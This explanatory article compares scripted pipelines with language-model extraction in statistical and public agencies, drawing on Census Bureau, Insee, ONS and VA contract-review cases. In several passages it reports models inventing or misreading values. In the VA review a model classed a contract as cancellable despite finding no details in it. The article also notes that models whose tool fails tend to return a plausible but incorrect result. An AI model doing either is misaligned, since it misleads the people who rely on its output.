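# Replacing scripted data pipelines with language models in scientific and public agencies

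## What changes when a language model replaces a script

Statistical offices, health agencies and regulators hold much of their information as free text, such as survey answers, award notices, patient notes and inspection reports. Before an agency can count or compare this information, a person or a program has to turn the text into values in named fields or codes from a fixed list. The US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey collects over 2 million written descriptions of jobs and employers that need codes, according to *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026).

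Agencies have long used clerks and scripted pipelines to turn source material into data. A scripted pipeline is a sequence of fixed programs that follow written rules. Some agencies have begun to give parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. In LLM extraction, the model reads text and returns values for named fields or codes.

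### One record, two routes

In an invented example, an agency's report on its 2025 spending contains the sentence "On 14 March 2025 the agency awarded £2.4 million to Calder Council for flood repairs." The agency wants to extract two fields from it, the date and the amount in pounds.

In a scripted pipeline, a parser opens the report file, extracts the text and splits it into sentences. The script then searches each sentence for set patterns of characters. The pattern for amounts might be `£[0-9.,]+( million)?`, which matches a pound sign, then digits, then optionally the word "million". A similar pattern finds a day, a month name and a year. A lookup table then converts "March" to 03 and "million" to 1,000,000, so the record holds 2025-03-14 and 2400000. Finally, a validation rule rejects any date outside 2025 and any amount above the programme's budget, and this record passes both checks.

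Suppose the report continues: "It paid a further £600,000 the following month, which took the total to £3 million." The date pattern finds nothing, because "the following month" contains no date. The amount pattern finds two matches, and if the programmer set it to keep the first, the pipeline stores 600000 with a blank date. If the writer had put the total first, the pipeline would have stored £3 million as a new award, and the validation rule would have accepted it. The programmer can add a rule to fix this, but will need another when a report uses a phrase the existing rules don't cover.

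Scripted pipelines often mix rules with statistics. The Census Bureau's older coding program, in use since 2012, matched answers against a dictionary of phrases from past clerical coding. When several codes fitted, a logistic regression (a formula that turns the matches into a probability for each code) picked the best one, and hand-written rules then corrected common mistakes. Beckhusen and colleagues report that a case went to a clerk if the probability for either the industry or the occupation fell below 88%. Once fitted to data, the regression was as fixed as the rules.

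In LLM extraction, the model receives a passage and a prompt, which is a written instruction such as "extract the date and amount of each award". It also receives a field schema, a machine-readable list of the fields and the type of value each may hold. The model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text so far. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is; at zero, the model picks the most probable token. The result is structured output, such as `{"award_date": "2025-03-14", "amount_gbp": 2400000}`, which the next program can load straight into a table.

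Many providers also offer constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of models on complex documents, describes how the provider compiles the schema into a grammar that rules out every token that would break the required form. For example, a field that must hold a number cannot hold "about £2.4m".

A language model improves on the script in the harder sentence. With both sentences in its prompt, it can work out that "the following month" means April 2025, and that £600,000 is the new payment while £3 million is a running total, without anyone writing a rule for either. But nothing in the schema stops it from returning 3000000, which is a valid number. And if the schema required a date but the passage had none, a model under constrained decoding would still have to write one. *ExtractBench* offers a related explanation for the surprising result that structured output modes sometimes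 lowered accuracy on complex schemas: the grammar prevents a model from skipping a field it cannot fill, which it could do when answering freely.

Fitting a schema is weak evidence that a model's output is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema, at temperature zero and with reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. Nearly all the output fitted the schema, but on ordinary text the best model gave exactly the right value in 83.0% of fields. Scoring required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". Such scoring can overstate errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), ten apparent errors were only differences in formatting, such as "TechCorp Inc" without its full stop, and the other thirteen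 were real.

### What an inspector finds afterwards

An inspector who doubts the £2.4 million figure can open the scripted pipeline, read the pattern, see which characters it matched and run the program again. The UK government's Analysis Function, which sets standards for analysts across the civil service, has built requirements around this kind of checking. *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP)* requires a pipeline, at a minimum, to keep manual steps to the fewest possible, use open-source software, pass peer review and leave an audit trail through version control, which stores every change to the code. Many older government systems don't meet these requirements, so a fair comparison is between language models and scripts as agencies actually run them.

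After LLM extraction, the inspector can read the prompt and the schema, but the output also depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. No line among the weights deals with months or running totals. The inspector can test the model on more sentences but cannot read off why it chose 2400000. If the model sits on a company's servers, the agency does not even have the weights. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty staff have in tracing outputs back to inputs among the main obstacles for statistical offices. A clerk's judgement cannot be read as a rule either, and agencies have long published data that rest on it.

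### Deterministic, reproducible, auditable, accurate

Arguments about models and scripts tend to confuse determinism, reproducibility, auditability and accuracy. A process is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input, code and settings. It is reproducible if another party can obtain the same result, within a stated tolerance, from the same data and method. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility in terms of "consistent" results, which need not be identical. A process is auditable if an outsider can trace a published value to its source and to the steps that produced it. It is accurate to the extent that its values are right, which people measure against a reference standard, a set of answers they have agreed to treat as correct.

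A process can have one of these properties and lack others. For example, the code behind the producer price index at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) was deterministic but inaccurate. The index tracks the prices that manufacturers pay and charge. In November 2020 ONS moved it to annual chain-linking, a method that resets the weights and the base prices every year and joins the yearly pieces into one series. The system updated the weights each year as planned but left the base prices at 2010. Heys explained in *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for producer price indices*, a letter from ONS to the statistics regulator, that the method had been "coded up incorrectly in our production system". The system repeated the mistake in every release until an analyst came across it in 2025.

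ONS showed the effect of the wrong base year with two made-up products, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. At the end of the year their prices were 121.5 and 97.2 on the 2010 base, compared with 117.1 and 172.8 a year before. The combined index is 0.3 × 121.5 + 0.7 × 97.2 = 104.5, which is 33.1% below the previous year's 156.1. With the same prices and weights but the correct base year, the fall is 29.8%. The old base made the product whose price had risen most since 2010 count too much. In the real series, the corrections raised average annual output inflation between January 2015 and June 2025 from 2.9% to 3.2%. Running the program twice would not have exposed the error, because both runs would have given the same result.

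A deterministic analysis is not always reproducible. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues built analysis tools for a physics laboratory that return identical results on every run (*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, 2026). But the instrument files open only in software licensed to a single workstation, so another laboratory without a licence cannot repeat the analysis.

Another agency could reproduce a published total without reproducing every record behind it. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 award notices through a model twice and gets different amounts for 40 of them, but the two totals differ by less than the rounding in the published table. Both totals might still be wrong, for example if the model read "£600k" as £600 in both runs.

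*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an LLM tool for finding hazards in engineered systems, designed to be auditable even though its output can vary between runs. Each run writes a file with the model, the temperature and the tool's version. A separate log records every call to the model, with a hash of the prompt and of the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. The developers say they cannot promise identical output from outside providers, and aim instead to prove what the tool sent and received. By default, however, the tool stores only the hashes, which can confirm that a prompt or reply is the original only if someone has kept the text elsewhere.

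An accurate process isn't necessarily traceable or consistent. A clerk who reads the invented sentence, types 2400000 and keeps no notes has produced a correct value that nobody can trace, and may well code the next hard case differently. A hosted model can leave an agency in the same position. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports measurements on fourteen commercial deployments, none of which reproduced its assessments byte for byte, even at the most deterministic settings it accepted. Where the final label stayed the same from run to run, the evidence cited for it often changed, which an inspector who checked only the labels would have missed.

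### Three ways to use a model

How much of this applies to an agency depends on where in the pipeline it puts the model.

The most familiar arrangement is a hosted model that generates text. The agency sends a prompt over the internet and a company's servers send back an answer. ONS has been developing one such tool, *Survey Assist*, to code the industry, and later the occupation, of people who answer its labour force survey. According to its public record, the tool first tries to match an answer directly to an industry code, which works for "Primary School" but not for "School". If the match fails, the tool searches the official code descriptions for candidates, and a Google Gemini model compares them with the answer and writes a follow-up question for the respondent. The record listed the tool as "pre-deployment". ONS does not control when Google updates the model, so it planned a module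 that would re-test the tool on a fixed set of responses and report any change.

An agency can instead store an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and have it pick from a fixed code list. The Census Bureau's new coder, built on Meta's Llama, works this way. Such a model scores each code on the list and writes no free text, so it can choose the wrong code but cannot invent one. The agency also decides when the weights change.

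In the remaining arrangement, the model writes code that then runs in production without it. Brian Quistorff of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has described using AI coding assistants to speed the move away from outdated programming languages. If staff review and store the resulting program, the agency again has a scripted pipeline, which an inspector can check like any other but which could still contain a mistake like the one in the ONS price index.

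Writing the code only once matters a good deal. Many people upload a data file to a chatbot, which writes new code for each analysis. Adamidis and colleagues write the result as R = f(D, P, τ, s), where D is the data, P the prompt, τ the temperature and s a random seed. Even the method can change with s. In their alternative, the model only chooses a fixed tool T and its settings x, and the tool computes R = T(D, x). They ran one analysis four times on each of four platforms. Their own tool gave identical results every time, while the three commercial models varied in their numbers and methods or failed to produce a valid result. The trial was small, and the tool's developers ran it. Identical results are guaranteed only as long as the model keeps choosing the same x. Somebody must also turn text, such as the sentence about Calder Council, into D before the tool can analyse it.

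### How far adoption has gone

Language models have replaced scripts less widely than the number of pilots suggests, at least in official statistics. *State of the Statistical System 2026*, a report by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), concluded that use of AI in official statistics "remains limited". In OSR's experience, producers were using AI mainly for research and development, testing and administrative support, with little in routine production. OSR added that nobody had an overall view of how much AI the system was using, so its finding is a judgement based on its regulatory work, not a count.

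The mood in the United States was more favorable. Speakers from several agencies presented their work at the AI Day for Federal Statistics in Washington on 30 April 2026. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences, which helped convene the event, summed up its theme in *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that AI was "no longer an experimental addition to federal statistics". Gerard (2026), in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI*, an account of the same afternoon for the National Academies, wrote that many agencies were "beginning to adopt" AI and described "active experimentation". The clearest example presented of a language model processing routine official data was the Census Bureau's coder, in production since late 2025. Much of the rest concerned coding assistants, data preparation, simulated survey answers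 and research posters.

Adoption looks wider in surveys that count trials along with production use. Choi and colleagues reported that 46% of the 41 national and international statistical organisations that answered a 2024 questionnaire were using or experimenting with AI for data processing. Work that such a survey would count can be far from producing a published figure. For example, a Canadian study in the International Journal of Population Data Science tried a model on 57,135 census answers about occupation to see whether it could identify child care workers in more detail than the standard codes allow. Some agencies outside official statistics have moved faster. According to the UK government's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*, officials have piloted a tool that uses several language models to identify themes in responses to live public consultations, covering 200,000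 responses so far.

People who build, run and audit these pipelines hold three main views on how to use language models in them. Some would keep processing the data with fixed code, and let a model help write that code or choose which program to run. Others would let the model extract the values, and would judge it as they would a clerk or an older program, by measuring its errors against values coded by experts. A third group would have the model draft each value and a person check it against the source before it enters the data.

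## The case for keeping fixed code in charge of the data

Supporters of fixed code start with the cases a rule can handle. Suppose the £2.4 million award to Calder Council also appears in the agency's payments database, under an award number. A query on that number returns the same amount every time. A model that reads the figure out of the report can at best match the query, and it may return the £3 million total instead or give different answers on different days. To catch such errors, the agency has to keep the prompts and replies, check a sample against the source and repeat the check when the model changes. It also has to pay for every model call, even though the amount is already in its database.

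Much official information has no such database behind it. Where the work requires understanding language, supporters of this view would let a model interpret the request and choose or write a program that produces the data. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) describes a narrow version of this approach from the software company Cantabular. A user asks a question in ordinary words, and the model translates it into a formal query. Established statistical software then does all the calculation and applies the rules that protect respondents' identities. If the model mistranslated the question, the software would return a correct table for the wrong question, but an inspector could spot the mistake by reading the query.

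### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In 2025 a US government team used a language model to extract values that an official database already held. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts, and in February President Trump ordered a review of all of them within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started work on 17 March at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. According to ProPublica (2025), he used AI to help write a review program and finished the first version on his second day.

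The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract document, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted the contract number, the total value and other details. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. Newer models could have processed more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

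The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica separately analyzed the prompts and found that the program sometimes had an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount. At other times the model took an unrelated number from the page. A short script could have looked up the correct values in public databases such as USASpending.

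The second pass made errors that a lookup could not have fixed. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field and still marked it munchable, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. A database of contract values does not show whether a hospital needs its ceiling lifts, and a keyword rule would probably have done no better.

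Lavingia acknowledged the errors in the values and said that VA staff later corrected them. He also said that he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says", and that no contract ended without human review. The VA gave a similar account, saying that its own experts carried out several rounds of review. ProPublica's evidence doesn't contradict this. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), a source supplied the code and results from some of the first runs, so the $34 million figures come from the program's raw output. By June 2025, the reporters had confirmed that at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 flagged contracts had been cancelled. But if staff did correct the values, they had to do it by hand afterwards, when a database query could have supplied the correct values at the start.

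VA officials may not have had much time to review contracts. On 21 February, weeks before Lavingia arrived, they had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary of a report by the VA's inspector general. The terminations themselves generally complied with the rules (Heckman, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, 2026).

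The inspector general's report also describes a much larger error, apparently made by ordinary software. According to Oliverio (2026), *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, the VA had first reported the value of those contracts as $120.9 billion. One entry of more than $21 billion should have been $74 million. Bureaucracy Times reports that the inspector general blamed a tracking dashboard that miscalculated contract values, and officials who did not know contracting terms. Members of Congress had already complained of "wildly inaccurate" values in a list that the VA sent them in May 2025. They had also noticed that the Federal Procurement Data System, the official record, did not show some of the listed contracts as cancelled, according to House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of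 Cancelled VA Contracts*. The affair supports using an authoritative record where one exists, but it is poor evidence that code is safer than a model in general.

### New code for every run

Where there is no record to look up, an agency can ask a model to write a program. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much the results vary when a model writes a new program for each run, by giving models the same data analysis task 480 times. They used six models, two styles of prompt and four temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. (One model did not accept a temperature setting, so all its runs used the default.)

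The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, split into 12 yearly files. The models had to write Python code that combined the files, marked reappointments, calculated a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fitted a regression of that rate on the number of appointments, and drew a chart. A record counted as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation had appeared before.

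Nearly all the output had the right columns and data types. Yet runs with identical settings could give different results, even at temperature zero, and the slope of the regression line varied in size and sign across the experiment. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

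The differences arose mainly while the scripts prepared the data. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Some broke sorting ties differently, which changed the appointment counted as first. Others kept records with no organisation, which affected the regression sample. The prompts were written to leave these choices open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might.

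People who are free to choose their own methods also reach different conclusions. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. An agency that publishes a monthly series avoids this variation by choosing one method and keeping it.

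Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the spread of results. A supporter of fixed code would instead review one script, store it and run only that. The experiment is compatible with both approaches, since any working script would have given the same slope on every run, whether or not the slope was right. It covered a single task, and unlike current coding agents, the models could not see an error and try again.

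### Tools that a model can call but not alter

Adamidis and colleagues define a typed tool as a function with a strict schema for its inputs. The method is fixed before the model is involved, so every valid call runs the same procedure. A call that breaks the schema fails before anything runs.

One of their tools measures regular patterns on laser-treated surfaces in electron microscope images. A researcher uploads an image and asks for the spacing of the pattern. The model reads the magnification, such as x40000, from the information bar on the image. It then checks a short configuration document, which specifies that questions about spacing need no particle analysis, and writes a call with two settings, `file_id` for the image and `mag_label` for the magnification. If it writes `magnification` instead of `mag_label`, the schema rejects the call. Otherwise the tool computes the spacing using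 that microscope's calibration and returns the answer for the model to present.

In terms of the earlier formula, R = T(D, x), Adamidis and colleagues split the variance of the result R into a part from the model's choice of the settings x and a part from the tool's execution. The second part is zero by construction, so an inspector who wants to know why two runs differ can compare two short lists of settings instead of reading two newly written programs.

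The comparison with commercial models used a different tool, one for analyzing photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser or lamp excites it. Each platform had to fit curves to spectra taken at many excitation powers and estimate an exponent b, which describes how fast the brightness of the emission peak grows with power. Every run used the same data file and the same plain-language request.

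| | Typed tool | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent b | 1.025 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | about 0.24, from invalid fits |
| Spread in peak intensity between runs | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | not applicable |
| Average time per run | 34 seconds | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one emission peak in its first run and two in each of the others, and it also changed how it subtracted the background. Claude found one peak in every run, but in most runs it was the wrong one, so a value of b close to the tool's did not show that the analysis was sound. The typed tool was not perfectly deterministic either. Two of its four output files were byte-for-byte identical, but a third differed in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient because of how computers round decimals.

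The comparison favoured the tool, which already contained one researcher's choices of curve, range and clean-up steps. The commercial models had to analyse the data without them. A fairer test would have given the models the same specification, or had one of them write a script once and run it four times. The experiment still reasonably represents what happens when a scientist uploads a file to a chatbot and asks for an analysis, but one dataset and four runs per platform are too few to establish a failure rate for either approach.

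Values other than 1.025 are also defensible. When the developers fitted the same data with a different curve and range, they got 1.036, which differs from 1.025 by less than the uncertainty of 0.027. The tool guarantees that the laboratory will use one method consistently.

### Proposals in code that a person can read

Statistical agencies alter survey records before releasing them so that nobody can identify a respondent. sdcMicro is a package for this work in the statistical language R. *AI-Assisted Statistical Disclosure Control with sdcMicro* (Templ, 2026) describes how a language model can help plan the alterations without access to the records. The model receives the names and types of the variables, the labels of their categories and a few summary counts.

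First the model proposes variables that could together identify a person, such as sex and type of housing. Once the user accepts the list, the model suggests several strategies. Each strategy is a set of calls to the package's existing functions, such as those that merge categories or add noise to incomes. The package checks the calls and tries each strategy on a copy of the data. A fixed routine then blanks out values until every record shares its identifying values with at least k − 1 others, a condition known as k-anonymity.

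The package scores the damage to the data as U = w₁S + w₂C + w₃IL, where S is the share of identifying values that the routine blanked out, C is the average loss of categories, IL measures the distortion of the numerical variables, and the weights w add up to 1. In an example with 4,580 records and k = 3, the best strategy blanked out 0.91% of the values, lost 2.86% of the categories and did not change the numerical variables. With equal weights, U = (0.0091 + 0.0286 + 0) / 3 = 0.0126. Given the scores, the model proposed two refinements, which scored worse, at 0.0282 and 0.0198. The user can read the model's reasons and the R code before accepting. In the package's graphical version, the accepted code goes into a script that anyone can run later without the model.

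*Detection & Extraction Workflows*, a chapter of an online book on using language models with data, praises this design but asks what happens if the model classes an identifying variable as harmless. The model made this kind of mistake in the package's own example, where it listed seven identifying variables, including sex and the roof and wall materials, but left out age. The instructions then show how a user can reject the list and add age by hand. If the user had accepted the original list, the fixed routine would have correctly reported that all records met the condition for those seven variables, but a neighbour who knew someone's age might still have been able to find that person's record.

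### Labels for a conventional classifier

France's statistical office, Insee, kept its language models out of routine production. It uses the description in each business's registration to assign the business a code from NACE, the European classification of economic activities. By the time of Insee's *Classifying companies in France using machine learning* (2023), its older tool, Sicore, was coding only 30% of cases automatically. Insee replaced Sicore with a text classifier, which is much smaller than a language model, learns from labelled examples and then assigns codes with fixed weights.

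When the European classification changed, the classifier needed new examples. Insee had 2.7 million descriptions labelled with old codes. An official table gave exactly one new code for 1.3 million of them. Each of the other 1.4 million had several possible new codes, usually two to five but more than 30 in extreme cases, according to Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026).

For each unclear case, a program looked up the permitted new codes and put them in a prompt with the business description and the official notes on each code. The model had to pick a code from the list, or return a blank if the description was too vague. Another program checked the answer's format and looked for invented codes. Insee used two open-weight models, running one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and took a majority vote of the three sets of answers.

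This produced about 1 million labels, which Insee combined with the 1.3 million from the table to retrain the classifier. The language models do not code new businesses, so their run-to-run variation can affect the training set but cannot give the same business different codes on different days. Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) described the labelling as a one-off experiment "not intended for production reproducibility".

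Pramil of Insee reported at a 2026 conference that the vote matched the experts' code in 78.3% of about 30,000 difficult cases. The experts were an imperfect standard, since when three of them coded the same cases independently, all three agreed only 62% of the time. The retrained classifier was about 80% accurate on a representative test set, roughly the same as its predecessor on the old codes.

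When Insee replaced the official table with a search for the codes whose notes best resembled the description, one model's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.3%. But the table starts from a business's old code, and in about 10% of the test cases that code was wrong and the right new code was missing from the list, so the model could not choose it.

### Choices that vary and errors that repeat

In all these designs, a model still makes some choice, and that choice can vary. According to sdcMicro's documentation, different runs may produce different strategies from the same input, even at temperature zero. Adamidis and colleagues observed almost no variation in the settings their model chose, but they did not prove that the choice is stable. They also cite a genomics system in which three models chose the same tools every time at the highest temperature. This is encouraging, but models can all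 choose the same wrong tool.

Adamidis and colleagues worry more about what a model does when a tool fails. Models tend to try another way to complete the task, and may return a plausible but incorrect result. The team therefore specifies in its configuration documents what the model should do after an error. They say a badly written document is worse than none, because it makes the model more likely to choose the wrong tool.

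A model can also make the same mistake every time it writes the code. In the photoluminescence test, Gemini missed the same unit conversion in all four runs and got similar values of b each time. Anyone who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled, although the fits were so poor that a glance at the chart would have revealed the problem. In Cui and Alexander's experiment, one model failed every time it had to write the program in stages. It always mishandled a file path at the second stage, but this did less harm because the program stopped.

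Human programmers build in errors of this kind too. After building a first version of the photoluminescence tool, the developers asked thirty questions of the doctoral student whose method it was meant to copy. Seven of her answers contradicted what they had built. For example, they had fitted the wrong type of curve and measured the area under the peak instead of its height. Without the interviews, the tool would have returned the same wrong numbers on every run, as the ONS price index did for years. The corrected tool came within 0.02 of the exponent she had worked out by hand and cut about two weeks of work to minutes. Interviews for such a tool take at most three half-hour sessions, and the first version takes about an hour to code, so most of the work is checking it against real data with someone who knows what the answer should look like.

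That approach needs a procedure that somebody can write down. The student had one after four years of practice. An agency that receives thousands of descriptions in people's own words often does not, and any rules it writes will miss phrasings that nobody foresaw, without flagging them. Insee's classifier can process such text and always gives the same code for the same description, but it gets about one business in five wrong. Insee knows this only because it compared the classifier's codes with a reference standard.

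## The case for letting the model extract and measuring its errors

Insee learned how often its classifier was wrong by comparing its codes with those of experts. Supporters of LLM extraction would test a language model the same way. They would have the model extract the values from the text, count its errors on a sample that experts have coded, and use it if the errors are few enough for the purpose. Brock Webb, who works at the Census Bureau, makes this case at length in *AI Workflow Design for Official Statistics* (2026), drawing on his experience of building such systems for federal statistical agencies.

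### What a pattern misses

In *Detection & Extraction Workflows*, the chapter of the book that discusses sdcMicro, Webb argues that people shouldn't trust fixed code to process free text just because it gives the same output every time. A pattern matches only what its author foresaw, so it will miss a date in an unexpected national format or an address typed into a name field. Webb calls this "invisible systematic error dressed up as reliability" because the program still finishes normally and reports no error.

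A careful programmer who counts blanks would notice the missing date in the Calder Council example, but the £3 million total, stored as a new award, would look like any other record.

Language models make mistakes too, but Webb argues that an agency can measure how their answers vary. The agency can send each passage to two models, count how often they differ, and pass those cases to a person. Webb had earlier built extraction systems from patterns and older machine learning, and found that maintaining the rules cost more in engineering time than it saved on model calls. The chapter therefore recommends a language model by default, even for dates, phone numbers and industry codes. Engineers would use the time saved to test the output.

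This slightly understates what scripts can do, because a programmer can make a script report whatever it fails to match. The Census Bureau's older automated coder, for example, sent any answer with a low probability to a clerk. No script can flag a wrong match that looks right, and neither can a pair of models if both make the same mistake.

### Counting disagreements

In *Classification & Coding Workflows*, Webb reports the results of trying the two-model method on 6,954 questions from federal surveys. Two models from different companies each classified every question into 152 subtopics under five broad topics, without seeing the other's answers.

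The two models chose the same topic and subtopic for 68.5% of the questions, and the pipeline accepted those answers automatically. For another 11.8%, both models reported high confidence but chose different topics. The pipeline kept both answers, because a question about health insurance costs, for instance, can be both economic and social. The other 19.7% went to a more capable model, which was given both answers and had to explain its decision. About 38 questions that none of the models could classify went to human experts. The two-model classification took about two hours and cost about $15.

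The rate at which two models disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If every question has exactly one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever the two differ. Their error rates e₁ and e₂ must then satisfy e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, where d is the share of questions on which they differ. Here d was 0.315, so the models' average error rate would be at least 15.8%. The true minimum is lower because some questions belong in two places.

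Webb's experiment measured how consistent the models were with each other, which leaves their accuracy unknown. It used Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.839 for topics and 0.687 for subtopics. But two models that make the same mistakes could score 1 and be wrong every time, and Webb acknowledges that models from different companies learn from overlapping text.

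To measure accuracy, someone has to read the source. In Webb's hypothetical example, a model reports that the American Medical Association appears in 47 public comments on a proposed rule. A manual check finds that 12 of them came from organisations with similar names, such as the American Medical Women's Association. A second model might have merged the same names, and asking the first to check its own work would probably not help much. *Why Design Matters*, the opening chapter of Webb's book, reports that leading models in one benchmark gained at most 1.8 percentage points from five rounds of self-correction, but scored almost perfectly with outside feedback.

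### Evidence about the process

Research has traditionally counted as reproducible if the same data and code give the same results. Webb accepts that a language model does not meet this standard, and proposes that agencies instead "demonstrate the process was sound and the result is defensible". An agency would show which models and prompts it used, how it settled disagreements, and what rule it used to accept a value.

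Statistical offices already defend the work of clerks by measuring its errors. A clerk's work can't be re-run like a script, and two clerks may assign different codes to the same answer. Offices therefore train clerks, have experts recode samples of their work and set a limit on errors. Anyone who accepts figures produced under these controls needs a reason to reject figures that a model produced under the same controls.

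A known error rate may be enough for a national table of occupations, but it may not be enough when the user cares about a single record. An auditor who wants to know whether Calder Council received £2.4 million gets little help from knowing that the model is right 98% of the time. Webb suggests attaching to each value the passage it came from, so that the auditor can read it. The agency has to build this in from the start. Webb's own survey project did not, and it took several days to work out afterwards which models, prompts and decisions had produced the results.

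Webb also wants agencies to make as few model calls as possible. Some older statistical methods, such as simulation, use random numbers too, but anyone with the seed can repeat them exactly. If a fixed or seeded method would work, calling a language model adds unnecessary variation, expense and audit work. Webb calls this overhead the "stochastic tax", and it grows when one model's output becomes the next model's input.

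This is hard to reconcile with the advice to use a model by default for dates and phone numbers. The two are consistent only if patterns rarely work well enough for such fields, which depends on the documents. A pattern will probably work well enough on 10,000 copies of one form but not on 10,000 letters.

### How the Census Bureau's old coder worked

The Census Bureau has tested this view in routine production. Its American Community Survey asks people for their employer's name, the kind of business, their occupation and their main duties. Each case needs an industry code and an occupation code. In 2024 there were 271 industry codes and 570 occupation codes (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*). Clerks assigned all the codes until 2012.

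Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely built the first coder from 1.5 million responses to the 2010 survey (*Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process*, 2014). A program cut each answer into words and phrases and looked up the codes that clerks had given to answers containing them. A word or phrase went into the coder's dictionary if it had appeared at least 30 times, or 15 times as a complete answer, and if at least half of those cases had the same code. For example, 45 people had written "waiter in restaurant" as their occupation, and clerks had coded 35 of them (78%) as waiters and waitresses, so the phrase went into the dictionary with that code.

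A new answer often matched several entries with different codes. For each candidate code, a logistic regression estimated the probability p that a clerk would have chosen it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

The x values included how often the phrase had appeared with that code, the number of words in the answer, and the respondent's age and sex. The program chose the code with the highest p.

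The developers then looked for codes that the program used too often or too rarely. For each code they calculated (O − E)² / E, where O is the number of times the program assigned it and E is the number of times clerks did. Experts studied the largest discrepancies and wrote rules to correct common mistakes. When the program coded half of all cases, these rules cut its disagreement with clerks on occupation from 10.0% to 8.4%, but made almost no difference for industry.

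To set the cut-off, the developers had their most experienced clerks recode 2,000 cases on which the program and a clerk had disagreed. A case scored +2 if the experienced clerk agreed with the program, −2 if they agreed with the first clerk, and 0 if both had been wrong. The developers sorted the cases from the highest probability to the lowest, kept a running total of the scores, and placed the cut-off about where the total turned negative, since beyond that point the program would have made the data worse than clerks alone.

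The program could then assign 56% of industry codes and 43% of occupation codes. It disagreed with clerks on 4.5% of those industry codes and 5.9% of those occupation codes, when clerks had to keep their own error rate to 5% or less. The coder for the 2000 census had handled about 55% of cases, but later checks found that it disagreed with clerks on about 10% of industries and 13% of occupations. Thompson and colleagues could have matched the 2000 coder's coverage but decided that the loss of quality was too great. They also had clerks recode a sample every month to find problem codes. The Census Bureau was therefore using some of the controls that Webb recommends, such as a confidence cut-off and regular checks on samples, more than ten years before it adopted a language model.

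### A language model that can only choose codes

The old coder's coverage hardly changed after that. When the Census Bureau replaced it, it was assigning 54% of industry codes and 43% of occupation codes.

The developers of its replacement first tried semantic search. A language model turned each answer, and each entry in the official indexes of jobs and industries, into a vector (a long list of numbers that represents its meaning). The search returned the entries with the highest cosine similarity to the answer, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where a and b are the two vectors. By this measure, "fireman" should be closer to "firefighter" than to "firewood cutter", despite the latter's similar spelling. Zakrzeski and colleagues reported that, in a test on 10,449 public responses from 2019, the share of cases given the best code for both industry and occupation rose from 29% to 51%.

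Semantic search can handle new job titles without retraining. But Beckhusen and colleagues list several weaknesses, including plausible but wrong matches and trouble with fine distinctions. They chose a different design for production, so the 51% figure does not apply to the coder now in use.

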